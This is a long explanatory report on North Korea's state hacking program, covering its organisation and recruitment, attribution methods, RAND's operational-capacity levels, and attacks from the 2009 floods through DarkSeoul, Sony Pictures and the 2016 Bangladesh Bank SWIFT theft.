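# North Korea's cyber program from DarkSeoul to the billion-dollar thefts, and whether it is on course for top-tier capability

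## Who hacks for North Korea, and how state attackers are ranked

North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) employs state hackers who spy on foreign governments and arms makers, sabotage computers, and steal money for a regime that sanctions have largely shut out of ordinary trade. The FBI blames them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The Binance theft is likely the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies running such operations, and in March 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed American accusations of cybercrime as "absurd slander", according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

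North Korea may now hack as well as the strongest states, or may soon, but the amounts stolen aren't enough to show it, because a thief of modest skill can empty a badly guarded account and an excellent intelligence agency may never steal any money. A fair comparison needs a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the amount stolen, and some confidence that North Korea carried out the attacks.

### The bureau and its recruits

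Most of the hackers answer to the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's primary foreign intelligence agency according to CNA's *Binance's US$6b crypto heist*. In a joint statement published by the UK government, the eleven governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which monitors sanctions on North Korea, say that the RGB and other bodies under UN sanctions carry out many of the thefts and frauds.

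Accounts differ on how the RGB organises its hackers. KBS World's *N. Korea's Hacking Groups* (2023), with help from Jeong Eun Chan, a South Korean professor, describes a Technical Reconnaissance Bureau with 15 to 20 hacking teams of its own. Analysts assume that this bureau and a unit they call Lab 110 direct the hacking groups. CNN puts the elite hackers in "Bureau 121", a cyberwarfare unit also under the RGB. Neither outlet explains how these bodies are related. Outsiders find it easier to sort the hackers by the work they do. Korea JoongAng Daily's *4.4 million attacks from North Korean IPs* gives the usual division, in which Lazarus steals from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, Andariel breaks into defence and technology companies, and Kimsuky gathers diplomatic and security intelligence.

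In July 2026 Kim Jong Un ordered the bureau's expansion after a meeting of the ruling party's Central Military Commission, where officials proposed wider functions and much stronger intelligence gathering, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cyberattacks on Korea's military hit five-year high*. An aggregator's summary of a South Korean newspaper story, *Kim Jong-un Orders Build-up of North Korea’s Cyberwarfare Forces*, gives its new name as the Reconnaissance Intelligence General Bureau, but English-language outlets were still using the old name in November.

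North Korea starts recruiting its hackers in childhood. According to the CNN account in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s hacking empire is the product of decades of elite training*, Kim Il-sung's government opened elite schools in Pyongyang in the 1980s for children gifted in science, mathematics and languages. Pupils got only limited, supervised time on computers. Each year the state picked the top 100 computer science students for further training at military universities, and sent a smaller group to China or Russia to learn advanced programming and hacking. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, compared this to how Eastern European countries raised athletes during the Cold War.

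A November 2026 Reuters report, relayed in Hindustan Times' *North Korea's army of hackers*, gives a similar account. The state chooses 150 to 200 pupils a year, some as young as 11 or 12, and sends the best to leading universities at 17. After more screening, a few join the military's cyber unit. Those not chosen learn to write software for remote jobs at Western companies. Successful hackers can earn foreign travel and apartments of up to 132 square metres, and their unit may keep up to 30% of what it steals, according to Mint's version of the report, *North Korea’s hacker army* (2026).

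Much of this comes from one man, Kim Heung-kwang, who trained state hackers before he fled to South Korea in 2004. He knows first-hand how children were selected, but he left about five years before the first cryptocurrency, Bitcoin, appeared, so what he says about bonuses for recent thefts is probably hearsay. Park Choong-kwon, now a South Korean member of parliament, has also described the selection of top students. He told AFP that the hacking unit took the best two students in his class at the National Defense University.

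North Korea keeps its experienced hackers more easily than South Korea does because they cannot quit. "Whether they want to be a hacker or not does not matter," Kim Heung-kwang said of the recruits. South Korea's military pays for its cyber officers' degrees, but companies offer better salaries. Of the 104 officers it commissioned between 2016 and 2019, 89 left after their seven years of obligatory service, according to figures the defence ministry gave a lawmaker.

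The number of North Korean hackers is uncertain. The usual figure, 8,400, comes from the South Korean military's Cyber Operations Command, which gave it to a parliamentary audit in October 2024. Two lawmakers passed it on, as The Korea Herald's *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024) reported. South Korea's National Intelligence Service has used the same figure. Estimates for 2019 ran from 1,800 to 7,000, a range so wide that the estimators are unlikely to have been counting the same people. Press reports of the 2024 figure do not explain the method behind it, so comparing it with the earlier estimates is not a reliable way to measure growth. Some reports call the 8,400 "hackers" and others "cyberwarfare personnel", which could include trainers and tool developers. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of several thousand. The budget is also uncertain.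 RAND (2024), a US research institute, repeated an allegation that cyber operations take 10% to 20% of North Korean military spending, or roughly $400 million to $800 million.

### Why one group has several names

KBS World's list of North Korean groups includes Lazarus, APT38, Temp.Hermit, Hidden Cobra, Reaper (also APT37), Group 123 and Nickel Academy. Outsiders coined all the names, and the number of units behind them is unknown. Each security company groups the intrusions it investigates by similarities in tools and habits, then names the group. A unit can therefore get two names when two companies see different parts of its work, or share a name with another unit when a company cannot tell them apart. The name Kimsuky came from a Russian security firm, and TraderTraitor came from the FBI.

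Even official bodies group these hackers differently. Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds*, which reports on the FBI's tracing of coins from several thefts, gives TraderTraitor, Lazarus Group and APT38 as names for the same actors. Japan's Financial Services Agency treats TraderTraitor as one part of Lazarus. The US Treasury wrote in 2019 that Lazarus attacks governments, militaries, banks, film companies, shipping lines and critical infrastructure. That is a wide range for one team and makes more sense if Lazarus is an umbrella name for several. On that reading, APT38, a name dating from 2018, refers to the specialists in robbing banks, and TraderTraitor refers to those who steal from cryptocurrency firms.

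This vagueness makes it harder to trace the attackers' learning curve. The FBI attributed both the Bybit and the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, but the shared label does not establish that the same individuals carried out both (IBTimes UK, *Who Is TraderTraitor?*, 2026).

### Ways in, and ways to take the money

An attacker needs a way into a network and something to run once inside, usually malware, which is software written to spy, steal, destroy or take control of a machine. The most prized way in is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so even a fully updated computer is vulnerable. RAND distinguishes attackers who can find a single zero-day from those with a steady supply, and its experts disagreed considerably about who belongs in the second group.

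Social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access, is a cheaper method. It ranges from a false email to a long fake friendship. TraderTraitor's hackers have posed as recruiters and sent their targets a job test containing malicious code. Because the employee opens the file willingly, ordinary defences offer less protection. The FBI (2024) has advised firms that hold large amounts of cryptocurrency to block company devices from running any program not on an approved list.

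In a supply-chain attack, hackers break into a supplier to reach its customers. According to Fortune (2026), the thieves reached Bybit this way, through the laptop of a developer at an outside platform that the exchange relied on.

Cryptocurrency is worth this effort because anyone who has an account's private key, a very long secret number, can transfer its coins. A blockchain is a public ledger of transfers, with identical copies on thousands of computers, and the network accepts any transfer that carries a valid signature made with the account's key. It cannot check who is using the key or why. Exchanges keep some of their coins in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can be paid quickly, and the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. For large sums, they commonly add multi-signature approval, which requires, say, three of five keyholders to sign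 a transfer. This protects against the theft of one key, but it does much less against an attacker who tampers with the signing system (the people, software and hardware that approve transfers), because several honest keyholders can then unknowingly approve a theft.

A bank that discovers a fraud can often call another bank and reverse the payment, but a blockchain has no central authority that can do this. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, only the holder of the key that now controls the coins can send them back.

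One large exception is the tokens that Tether and Circle issue to stand for US dollars. These tokens exist as entries in a program that the issuer controls and can order to refuse all transfers from a given address. After the Binance theft, Tether, Circle and others helped to freeze close to $3 billion within a day. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer who could do this, which probably explains why the FBI has seen TraderTraitor converting stolen assets mainly into ether.

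### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an attack, relies on several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead. Programmers reuse their work, so analysts who find the same unusual code in two attacks suspect a common author. But anyone who has a sample of the code can imitate it. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that bore a technical fingerprint of Lazarus. Researchers at the Russian security firm Kaspersky showed that the fingerprint was forged, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

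Infrastructure means the servers, internet addresses and email accounts that an attacker uses. A single address is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. In October 2026 South Korean authorities counted 4,404,101 probes of the country's financial systems from North Korean internet addresses. Korea JoongAng Daily cautioned that attackers can fake or reroute such addresses, so the count does not show that North Korea was behind the probes. Linked accounts that the same people used over several years are much harder to fake.

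Cryptocurrency thefts also leave a trail on a ledger that anyone can read. If coins from a new theft arrive at addresses that earlier received coins from a theft with a known culprit, the two thefts probably share a launderer. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, another tracing firm, named North Korea within a day of the Binance theft. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than two independent findings would be, because both firms read the same public record. Any mistake in the earlier attributions also carries over to the new one, and thefts that share a launderer may have been carried out by different hackers.

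Criminal charges make the most evidence public. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack and several later ones, and published a long affidavit that linked email accounts, malware and internet addresses. Outsiders could check the reasoning, but no court has tested it because North Korea will not hand him over.

Most official attributions offer far less evidence. The FBI (2025) said North Korea "was responsible" for the Bybit theft and labeled the activity TraderTraitor. It used almost the same words for Binance and listed 628 addresses for other firms to block, but as Monitorul de Galati's *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord* (2026) noted, it did not publish its evidence. The same day, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026), but he named no other suspect.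 The MSMT's long survey of the program combines submissions from member states with private intelligence and open sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), but readers cannot inspect what the states submitted.

An attribution to North Korea is most trustworthy when different kinds of evidence agree and at least some of that evidence is public. Attributions are generally more reliable about the country than about the unit, and least reliable about individuals.

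### RAND's five levels

The scale comes from the same 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. To work out how well companies would need to guard them, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

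| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
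| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full. Their exact wording matters more than the titles, which RAND offers only as examples. An OC3 operation is comparable to "ten individuals who are experienced professionals in information security", with "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure but no preexisting access to the organization". The level also includes lone insiders, who have fewer resources but already have access.

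An OC4 operation has a staff of "100 individuals who have experience in a variety of relevant professions", including computing, human intelligence and physical operations. They have "vast infrastructure and access to state resources" such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

RAND reserves OC5 for "the handful of operations most prioritized by the world's most capable nation-states". Such an operation has 1,000 people with "experience and expertise years ahead of the (public) state of the art", working for years on up to $1 billion with "state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades". That is ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. Money alone would not get a newcomer to OC5, because it would also need knowledge that is not public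 and access that takes decades to build.

Each level describes an operation, and a country's hackers normally work at several levels. RAND puts even experienced hackers at OC1 when they attack many targets at random. So "North Korea is OC4" would loosely mean that it can mount some OC4 operations, and a top-tier country is one that can mount an OC5 operation when it matters enough. The levels don't depend on how much damage an operation does or how much it steals.

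RAND paired each level with a standard of protection, and Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for a non-profit task force that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They use the OC5 definition to describe the threat, and they think the companies will need SL5 most once AI systems come close to doing AI research without people.

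Outsiders can't count an operation's staff or read its budget, so in practice analysts infer its level from its methods. Some methods reveal little. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged social engineering and software supply chain attacks feasible even at OC1, mostly because they exploit the defender's mistakes. Others are more informative. In the 2024 study, eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach below OC4. RAND also warned that the best operations often go undiscovered for years, so a ranking based only on known attacks will tend to understate the strongest attackers.

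## 2009 to 2014: disruption and data destruction in South Korea and at Sony

In the first attacks that South Korea and the United States blamed on North Korea, the attackers blocked websites, erased tens of thousands of computers and tried to suppress a film, but earned no money. Between 2009 and 2014 they also learned to work unnoticed inside a victim's network for months, a skill their later thefts would require.

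### Floods of junk traffic, 2009 and 2011

On 4 July 2009, US Independence Day, a distributed denial-of-service attack began on dozens of websites in South Korea and the US. In this kind of attack, the attacker secretly infects thousands of computers, together called a botnet, and orders them all to contact the same site at once so that real visitors can't get through. This botnet had more than 150,000 machines, most of them in South Korea, according to *Ten Days of Rain* (2011), a study by the American antivirus company McAfee. The targets included the White House, the New York Stock Exchange and South Korea's presidential office. Many South Korean sites went offline, but the American ones only slowed down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea likely source of DDoS attacks against South Korean sites*. On 10 July the botnet's operators sent it an update that deleted the users'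 documents and overwrote the start of each disk with text beginning "Memory of Independence Day".

A second flood began on 4 March 2011, exactly 20 months after the first. It hit 40 sites, 14 of which had also been targets in 2009. Only two of the 40 were American, and both belonged to US forces in Korea. McAfee thought a South Korean file-sharing site was one likely source of the infections. Infected computers took orders from servers that only relayed messages from a hidden second layer, so shutting down a relay server did little to help defenders. The attackers encrypted parts of their software in several ways to slow analysis. After ten days at most, the software erased each infected computer's files and damaged its disk so that it could not start.

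McAfee's analysts could not see why anyone would put so much engineering into blocking websites for ten days, and compared it to "bringing a Lamborghini to a go-cart race". Their best guess was that North Korea or its sympathisers were testing how quickly South Korea could detect and stop an attack. According to DefenceTalk, they thought there was a 95 percent chance that the same culprits were behind both floods, although they call the evidence circumstantial in their paper.

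The security blog flyingpenguin's *10 Days of Rain Mistakes* objected to McAfee's praise of the attackers' sophistication, because McAfee's own analysis had found some clumsy programming. A copying error made the software delete any file whose extension merely began with ".java". The software also filled files with zeros and then needlessly packed the zeros into an archive. McAfee took this as a sign that several programmers had worked on the code without understanding all of it. The criticism of the workmanship is fair, but the layered servers suggest an organised team with time to plan.

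South Korea's National Intelligence Service blamed North Korea for the 2009 flood, and Seoul also believes the North attacked the servers of Nonghyup, a South Korean bank, in 2011, according to Claims Journal (2013). Nonghyup's websites were on the target lists for both floods, and in 2013 the attackers hit the bank again with a much more damaging attack.

### DarkSeoul, 20 March 2013

At 2 p.m. on 20 March 2013, computer screens went blank at three South Korean broadcasters (KBS, MBC and YTN) and three banks (Shinhan, Nonghyup and Jeju). Security companies call the attack DarkSeoul. In a message on the machines, "The WhoIs Team" claimed to have taken and then deleted the victims' accounts and data, as Dark Reading's *'Loud' Data-Annihilation Cyberattacks Hit South Korean Banks, Media Outlets* reported that day. The security firm Dell SecureWorks also listed Nonghyup's insurance arm, Lotte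 Card and Woori Bank as victims. The attack did not infect military or government networks.

The attackers had entered some of these networks months before. According to Dark Reading, they left a logic bomb on some machines, which is malware that does nothing until a set time, in this case 20 March. PRI (2016) instead describes planted code that waited for a command, then deleted stored data and spread malware to other machines. Both accounts could be true of different machines. The malware wiped the master boot record, the section at the start of a disk that a computer needs to start up, and erased the data on the disks.

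The authorities first counted about 32,000 affected machines and in April raised the figure to 48,000, including servers and cash machines. Dark Reading's *South Korea Changes Story On Bank Hacks* reported that by the Friday after the attack the Jeju and Shinhan banks had restored their networks, but the broadcasters had recovered only 10% of their wiped systems and expected full recovery to take weeks. Claims Journal reported that banks had trouble for two to five days. The broadcasters stayed on air, but their staff could not log on to the news systems for several days. A financial regulator said the attack had not compromised bank records or personal data.

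International Business Times' *Cyber Espionage Campaign Aims To Steal Classified Information* reported that investigators at first traced the attack to an internet address in China. Officials then revised their account, saying someone elsewhere might have infected the suspect machine. On 10 April a joint team of ministries, intelligence officers and civilian experts blamed the RGB, which it said had prepared the attack for at least eight months. The team had traced the attack to six computers in North Korea that had connected to South Korean servers through more than 1,000 overseas addresses, according to the news report *South Korea says North Korea behind computer crash in March*. The attackers had relayed their malware through 49 points in ten countries, and DefenceTalk reported that North Korea had used 22 of them in past attacks.

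The reused relay points are better evidence than a single Chinese address, but they depend on the earlier attacks having been attributed correctly. Cisco, the network equipment maker, raised the possibility that ordinary criminals had wiped the machines to hide a theft, much as gangs had recently flooded banks with traffic to hide thefts. But broadcasters are an unlikely target for thieves, and the regulator had found no sign of tampering with bank records. On 26 March, attacks following the same pattern hit Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, and a related organisation, NKnet. North Korea had a motive to silence both, while thieves had no obvious reason to attack either.

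The security company Palo Alto Networks questioned the attribution in a later analysis, writing that no strong evidence of North Korean involvement had emerged apart from the Chinese address. That judgment looks too harsh if Seoul was right about the six computers, but outsiders had little means of checking Seoul's claim.

### The spying behind the wiping

In July 2013 McAfee reported that DarkSeoul was part of a spying campaign that had run since at least 2009. It named the campaign Operation Troy because the word "Troy" kept appearing in the malware's compile paths, which are traces in finished software of the folders on the programmer's computer. Help Net Security's *Dissecting operation Troy* explained that these paths suggested the spying tools and the wiper came from a single development project.

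The spies targeted South Korean and American forces. In 2009 they planted malware on a social media site that South Korean military personnel used, according to The Hacker News' *Operation Troy espionage campaign* (2013). The malware searched infected computers for military terms in English and Korean, including the names of bases and weapons systems. It then encrypted matching documents and sent them to the attackers' servers, according to a news story reposted by Derechos. It is unclear how much, if anything, the spies obtained. In *More Shots Fired on the Cyber Front*, CISAC, Stanford's security centre, wrote only that the group "tried to steal national security information".

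According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attack on South Korean targets part of a larger cyber-espionage campaign*, the attackers had also been trying since 2009 to install a wiper on their targets' machines. They could therefore use the same access to spy in peacetime and to destroy data in a crisis. The journalist Fahmida Rashid reported McAfee's warning that the effect could be "devastating" if military networks went down just after an enemy had gathered intelligence from them. She added that South Korea planned to double its cybersecurity budget and train 5,000 cyber specialists.

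McAfee also concluded that the two activist groups that had claimed credit for the attacks, the WhoIs team and the "NewRomanic Cyber Army Team", were invented to mislead investigators, but it did not name the real attackers. A few weeks earlier Symantec, another American security company, had also tied many of the major attacks on South Korea over four years to one group, according to Softpedia (2013). The case that one group was responsible was therefore stronger than the public case that it was North Korean.

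### Inside Sony Pictures

Sony Pictures Entertainment planned to release *The Interview* on 25 December 2014. In the comedy, the CIA recruits two American television journalists to assassinate Kim Jong Un. That summer, North Korea's state news agency called the film "reckless US provocative insanity", and in October North Korea's government sent a letter of protest to the US National Security Council.

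The fullest account of the attack on Sony is the FBI affidavit attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Park Jin Hyok. From 2 September 2014, someone using the Facebook name "Andoson David" looked up Sony's staff and the film's actors. This account and others sent them links to malware disguised as nude photographs of celebrities. The malware also installed a working screensaver with pictures of a model to avoid suspicion. The FBI found no sign that anyone at Sony had clicked on the links posted on the actors' pages.

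The attackers probably got in through a more ordinary trick. On 25 September a Sony employee received an email that appeared to come from an executive at a real company, with a link to a supposed advertising video. The linked file had "(Adobe Flash)" in its name, which made it look like a video, but it was a program that let the attackers list the computer's files and collect information from it. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony computers contacted a Chinese address written into the malware seven times, six of them using one employee's account.

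The attackers spent about two months inside the network before they revealed themselves. They copied large amounts of data and learned the network well enough to write the names of about 10,000 Sony computers into their malware. They also prepared nine scripts to attack machines running Unix or Linux, operating systems common on servers, and seem to have written five of them specifically for Sony. The wiping destroyed much of the evidence, so the FBI could not fully reconstruct these weeks, but connection logs showed when the stolen data left the network.

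On Friday 21 November Sony's executives received an email that demanded "monetary compensation" for unspecified harm and did not mention the film. The following Monday, employees who logged in saw a window reading "Hacked By #GOP", for "Guardians of Peace", and heard gunshots and a scream. Meanwhile the malware made thousands of computers unusable by overwriting the master boot record and the master file table, the index of where each file sits on a disk. Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to stop the malware spreading. The attackers also took over about 21 of the studio's Twitter accounts.

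They then began publishing what they had stolen. On 1 December they released a first large batch of nearly 25 gigabytes, according to the security company Flashpoint. The leaks included unreleased films, such as a new version of *Annie*, as well as employees' emails, salaries and personal details. On 5 December the attackers threatened employees' families.

On 8 December a message in the group's name told Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism", and on 16 December another warned people to stay away from cinemas showing *The Interview* and referred to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fortune (2014) reported that many cinemas dropped the film and Sony cancelled its Christmas release. President Obama said the studio had "made a mistake", and on 24 December Sony released the film online and in a few cinemas. The attackers never leaked *The Interview*, although one of the servers they wiped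 held a copy.

The same attackers also targeted two other companies, which fared better than Sony. They sent malware to employees of AMC Theatres, an American cinema chain due to show the film, but the FBI found no evidence that they got in. They did enter the network of Mammoth Screen, a British company developing a television drama about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea, but the intrusion was detected and removed.

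### The dispute over who attacked Sony

North Korea denied responsibility but said the attack "might be a righteous deed" by its supporters. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible, giving three grounds in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The wiper shared code, encryption methods and deletion techniques with malware that the FBI attributed to North Korea. Internet addresses written into the wiper had communicated with addresses in known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those used in the March 2013 attack on South Korea. The FBI said it had further evidence that it had to keep secret to protect its sources.

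Many security experts found the public evidence weak. Rob Graham, the head of a security research firm, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Security experts*) that it mostly repeated what people already knew. Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called it "circumstantial at best", because other hackers can reuse old code and analysts can easily misread it. TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack* quoted a writer at the legal site Lawfare, who noted that a third country might know the characteristics of North Korean attacks and copy them.

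Some doubters suspected an insider. Marc Rogers, a researcher at the internet company CloudFlare, argued that only someone with extensive knowledge of Sony's systems could have put its file paths and passwords into the malware. The security company Norse proposed a suspect, a technically trained employee whom Sony had laid off in 2014 after ten years, according to Benton's *What If North Korea Wasn’t Behind the Sony Hack?*. *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack* (Lemos, 2014) reported that Norse presented its theory to the FBI on 29 December.

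Schneier doubted the insider theory because an insider would not have needed so many hacking tools. He also questioned North Korea's role, since the attackers had brought up the film only after the press speculated about North Korea, and they might have been ordinary hackers who found the political angle amusing. Yet he had trouble believing that the US government would formally accuse North Korea without believing it was responsible, and he thought the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, might have secret proof.

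In January 2015, the New York Times reported that the NSA had begun breaking into North Korean networks in 2010 and could follow the country's hackers, according to current and former officials. The information helped persuade Obama to blame North Korea for the Sony attack, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *NSA hacking since 2010 led US to blame N. Korea*. This account explained the government's confidence, but it gave outsiders no evidence to examine and relied on officials who had an interest in defending their own judgment.

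The 2018 complaint gave them much more. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018) called the 172-page complaint "unusually in-depth". Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and their findings bear on each of the main objections.

An outsider who had spent two months in the network could have collected the computer names that Rogers and Norse thought pointed to an insider. Schneier's argument about the timing fails too, because "Andoson David" was already researching *The Interview* in early September, about eleven weeks before the attack became public. Imitation is harder to rule out, because anyone can copy code. But someone using a North Korean internet address also scanned a Sony web server on 22 September, and in December the same address connected to an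 email account whose user had researched Sony's executives. An impostor would have needed to control that address for months, along with the linked accounts. A very capable intelligence agency could have done that, but North Korean responsibility is much more likely.

The complaint does not prove every detail of the FBI's version of events. It links Park to the attacks through online accounts that other people may have shared, so its evidence against the North Korean state is stronger than its evidence against him personally. It is still the best public evidence of who was responsible for any attack in this period, and it leaves little support for the theory that insiders carried out the Sony attack.

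### What outsiders made of the attackers' skill

Outsiders disagreed about how skilled the hackers were, partly because they judged different things. Timothy Junio, commenting for Stanford's CISAC on the South Korean attacks, said they showed that attackers with low capability can do major damage. He contrasted the hackers with the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and said the hackers had waited for users to make mistakes.

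After the Sony attack, an American official said that North Korea lacked the ability to carry out parts of it and had probably hired foreign hackers. *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (Lever, 2014) reports that John Dickson, a former air force intelligence officer, also doubted that the North Koreans had managed without outside help. In *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack*, Schneier called the official's claim "nonsense" because North Korea had had extensive offensive capabilities for years. Yet he had also written that nothing about the attack was sophisticated enough to indicate a government. His two views are consistent if the attack was easy enough to be well within North Korea's abilities. The complaint supports that reading, since it describes North Korean programmers at work and no foreign contractors.

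The attackers had become more patient. In 2009 and 2011 they needed only to infect poorly protected home and office computers and direct their traffic at websites. For DarkSeoul they entered several organisations, stayed for months and attacked them all on the same afternoon. At Sony they chose their victims individually, learned the layout of a large company's network, copied its data unnoticed and adapted their malware to its machines. They could also use stolen information to put pressure on a victim, although their demand for money failed, as they complained in later emails.

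As far as investigators could establish, the attackers got into Sony without a zero-day, after one employee opened a malicious file. Public accounts of DarkSeoul do not show the use of a zero-day either, but that is weak evidence about what the group could have done if it had needed to.

The hackers were also careless about hiding. According to the complaint, they usually concealed their location with anonymising services but sometimes connected directly from North Korea. They opened several false accounts from the same device, and after the Sony attack they used the same aliases to send malware to American defence contractors, as PBS reported. They reused code too, and a file-deletion routine from the Sony attack later helped the FBI link that attack to malware from bank thefts.

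## 2015 to 2018: thefts from banks through the SWIFT payment network

The hackers who attacked Sony were looking for banks to rob while they were still inside the studio's network. On 7 and 8 October 2014, someone using an account that the FBI ties to the group looked up banks in Bangladesh, according to the U.S. Department of Justice complaint against Park Jin Hyok. Sixteen months later, the group tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. By 2018 it had tried to rob banks in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but had failed to get most of the money it went after.

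### How banks pay each other

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a consortium of financial institutions that runs a messaging network for banks. The network carries messages such as payment instructions but does not move money. For example, a central bank that keeps dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York can make a payment by sending a SWIFT message that instructs the New York bank to transfer money from the central bank's account. The money may go through one or more correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and can therefore connect two banks that don't deal with each other directly.

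The New York bank trusts the message because the network confirms which institution sent it, but the bank cannot check who typed it. Each member bank writes, authenticates and stores its messages on its own computers, often with a program named Alliance Access, and must secure those computers itself. An intruder who controls them and can pass for an authorised employee can send a payment order that passes all the network's checks. The FBI calls such messages "real but fraudulent".

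The thieves therefore had no need to break into SWIFT, and they are not known to have done so. *APT38* (Fraser, O'Leary and colleagues, 2018), a study of the bank thefts for the American security company FireEye, reported no breach of the network itself in any case its authors had investigated. The bank's software did not have to be faulty either. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the attackers exploited the bank's poorly secured local systems rather than a flaw in SWIFT's program, according to Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform*.

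### A job application to Bangladesh Bank

On 29 January 2015 someone using the name Rasel Ahlam emailed sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, asking for a job and linking to a résumé. Ten staff received the same message on 23 February. Someone had earlier used the account that sent it to look up the email address of an actor in the film *The Interview*. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file behind the link, and the FBI thinks this may be how the attackers got in.

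By March they had saved a backdoor on the network, meaning malware that lets an intruder get back in. It disguised its traffic as TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing. Many monitoring systems ignore TLS traffic because they cannot read it.

In May 2015, nine months before any money arrived, accomplices opened bank accounts in the Philippines under fictitious names. By late June one of the group's email accounts had 37 Bangladesh Bank addresses in its contacts. In August the attackers sent the same job application to staff at other Bangladeshi banks, so they may not yet have settled on the central bank.

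Most of their known movement inside the bank came in the last two weeks. On 20 January 2016 they installed a second backdoor, NESTEGG, which ran in a computer's memory and left little on its disk. When the computer was about to shut down, NESTEGG wrote part of itself back to the disk so that it could restart later. On 29 January the attackers tried at least four times to log in to the machine that handled SWIFT messages. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account on the bank's system. The group was targeting that exchange at the same time, and the FBI concluded that someone running several break-ins at once had mixed them up.

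Security Affairs reported that investigators had found second-hand network switches at the bank and no firewall, the basic filter that blocks unwanted connections. An intruder who reached one office computer faced few obstacles on the way to the rest. The attackers' success in reaching the SWIFT machine is therefore weak evidence of skill, and their malware is better evidence.

### The malware that hid the transfers

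After the theft, someone in Bangladesh uploaded the attackers' tools to a public malware collection. Researchers at the British defence contractor BAE Systems took them apart in BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016). The main program worked like this:

1. Alliance Access makes a check before it lets anyone alter its database of messages. The malware overwrote two bytes of that check in the computer's memory with instructions that do nothing, so a failed check counted as a passed one.
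2. The malware searched the bank's messages for the fraudulent transfers listed in its settings file and deleted the matching records.
3. It rewrote the amounts in messages that reported the account's balance, so that the missing money would not show.
4. Alliance Access also sends confirmations to a printer. The malware intercepted these and sent doctored copies to the bank's printer, using a page format written for one model of HP LaserJet. It then overwrote the print files with zeros.

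Every hour the program also reported to a server in Egypt whether the bank's staff had logged in or out. It ran in a loop until 6 a.m. on 6 February 2016.

BAE's researchers concluded that the malware was built for this one theft by people who knew Alliance Access well. Timestamps can be faked, but if those in the files are genuine, the makers finished the main component on 5 February, when the theft was already under way. Finishing that late looks less polished than the months of preparation suggest.

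The attackers meant to leave none of this behind. At 6 a.m. on 6 February, the main program was due to signal a companion program to erase it beyond recovery. But bank staff had shut the server down on 5 February, and when they restarted it the next day, the main program failed to send the signal. BAE's analysis, and part of the case against North Korea, depended on this accident.

### Thirty-five orders over a long weekend

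The attackers sent their orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, after the central bank's staff had gone home. It was still a working Thursday in New York, but the weekend in Bangladesh falls on Friday and Saturday. On Friday the few people at the office in Dhaka found that the printer for SWIFT messages had failed and took it for an ordinary fault. By the time they understood what had happened, New York had closed for its own weekend. The Philippines, where most of the money was going, had a public holiday on Monday 8 February for the Lunar New Year. The receiving branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation did not act on Dhaka's request to stop the payments until Tuesday, and by then most of the money had left the accounts.

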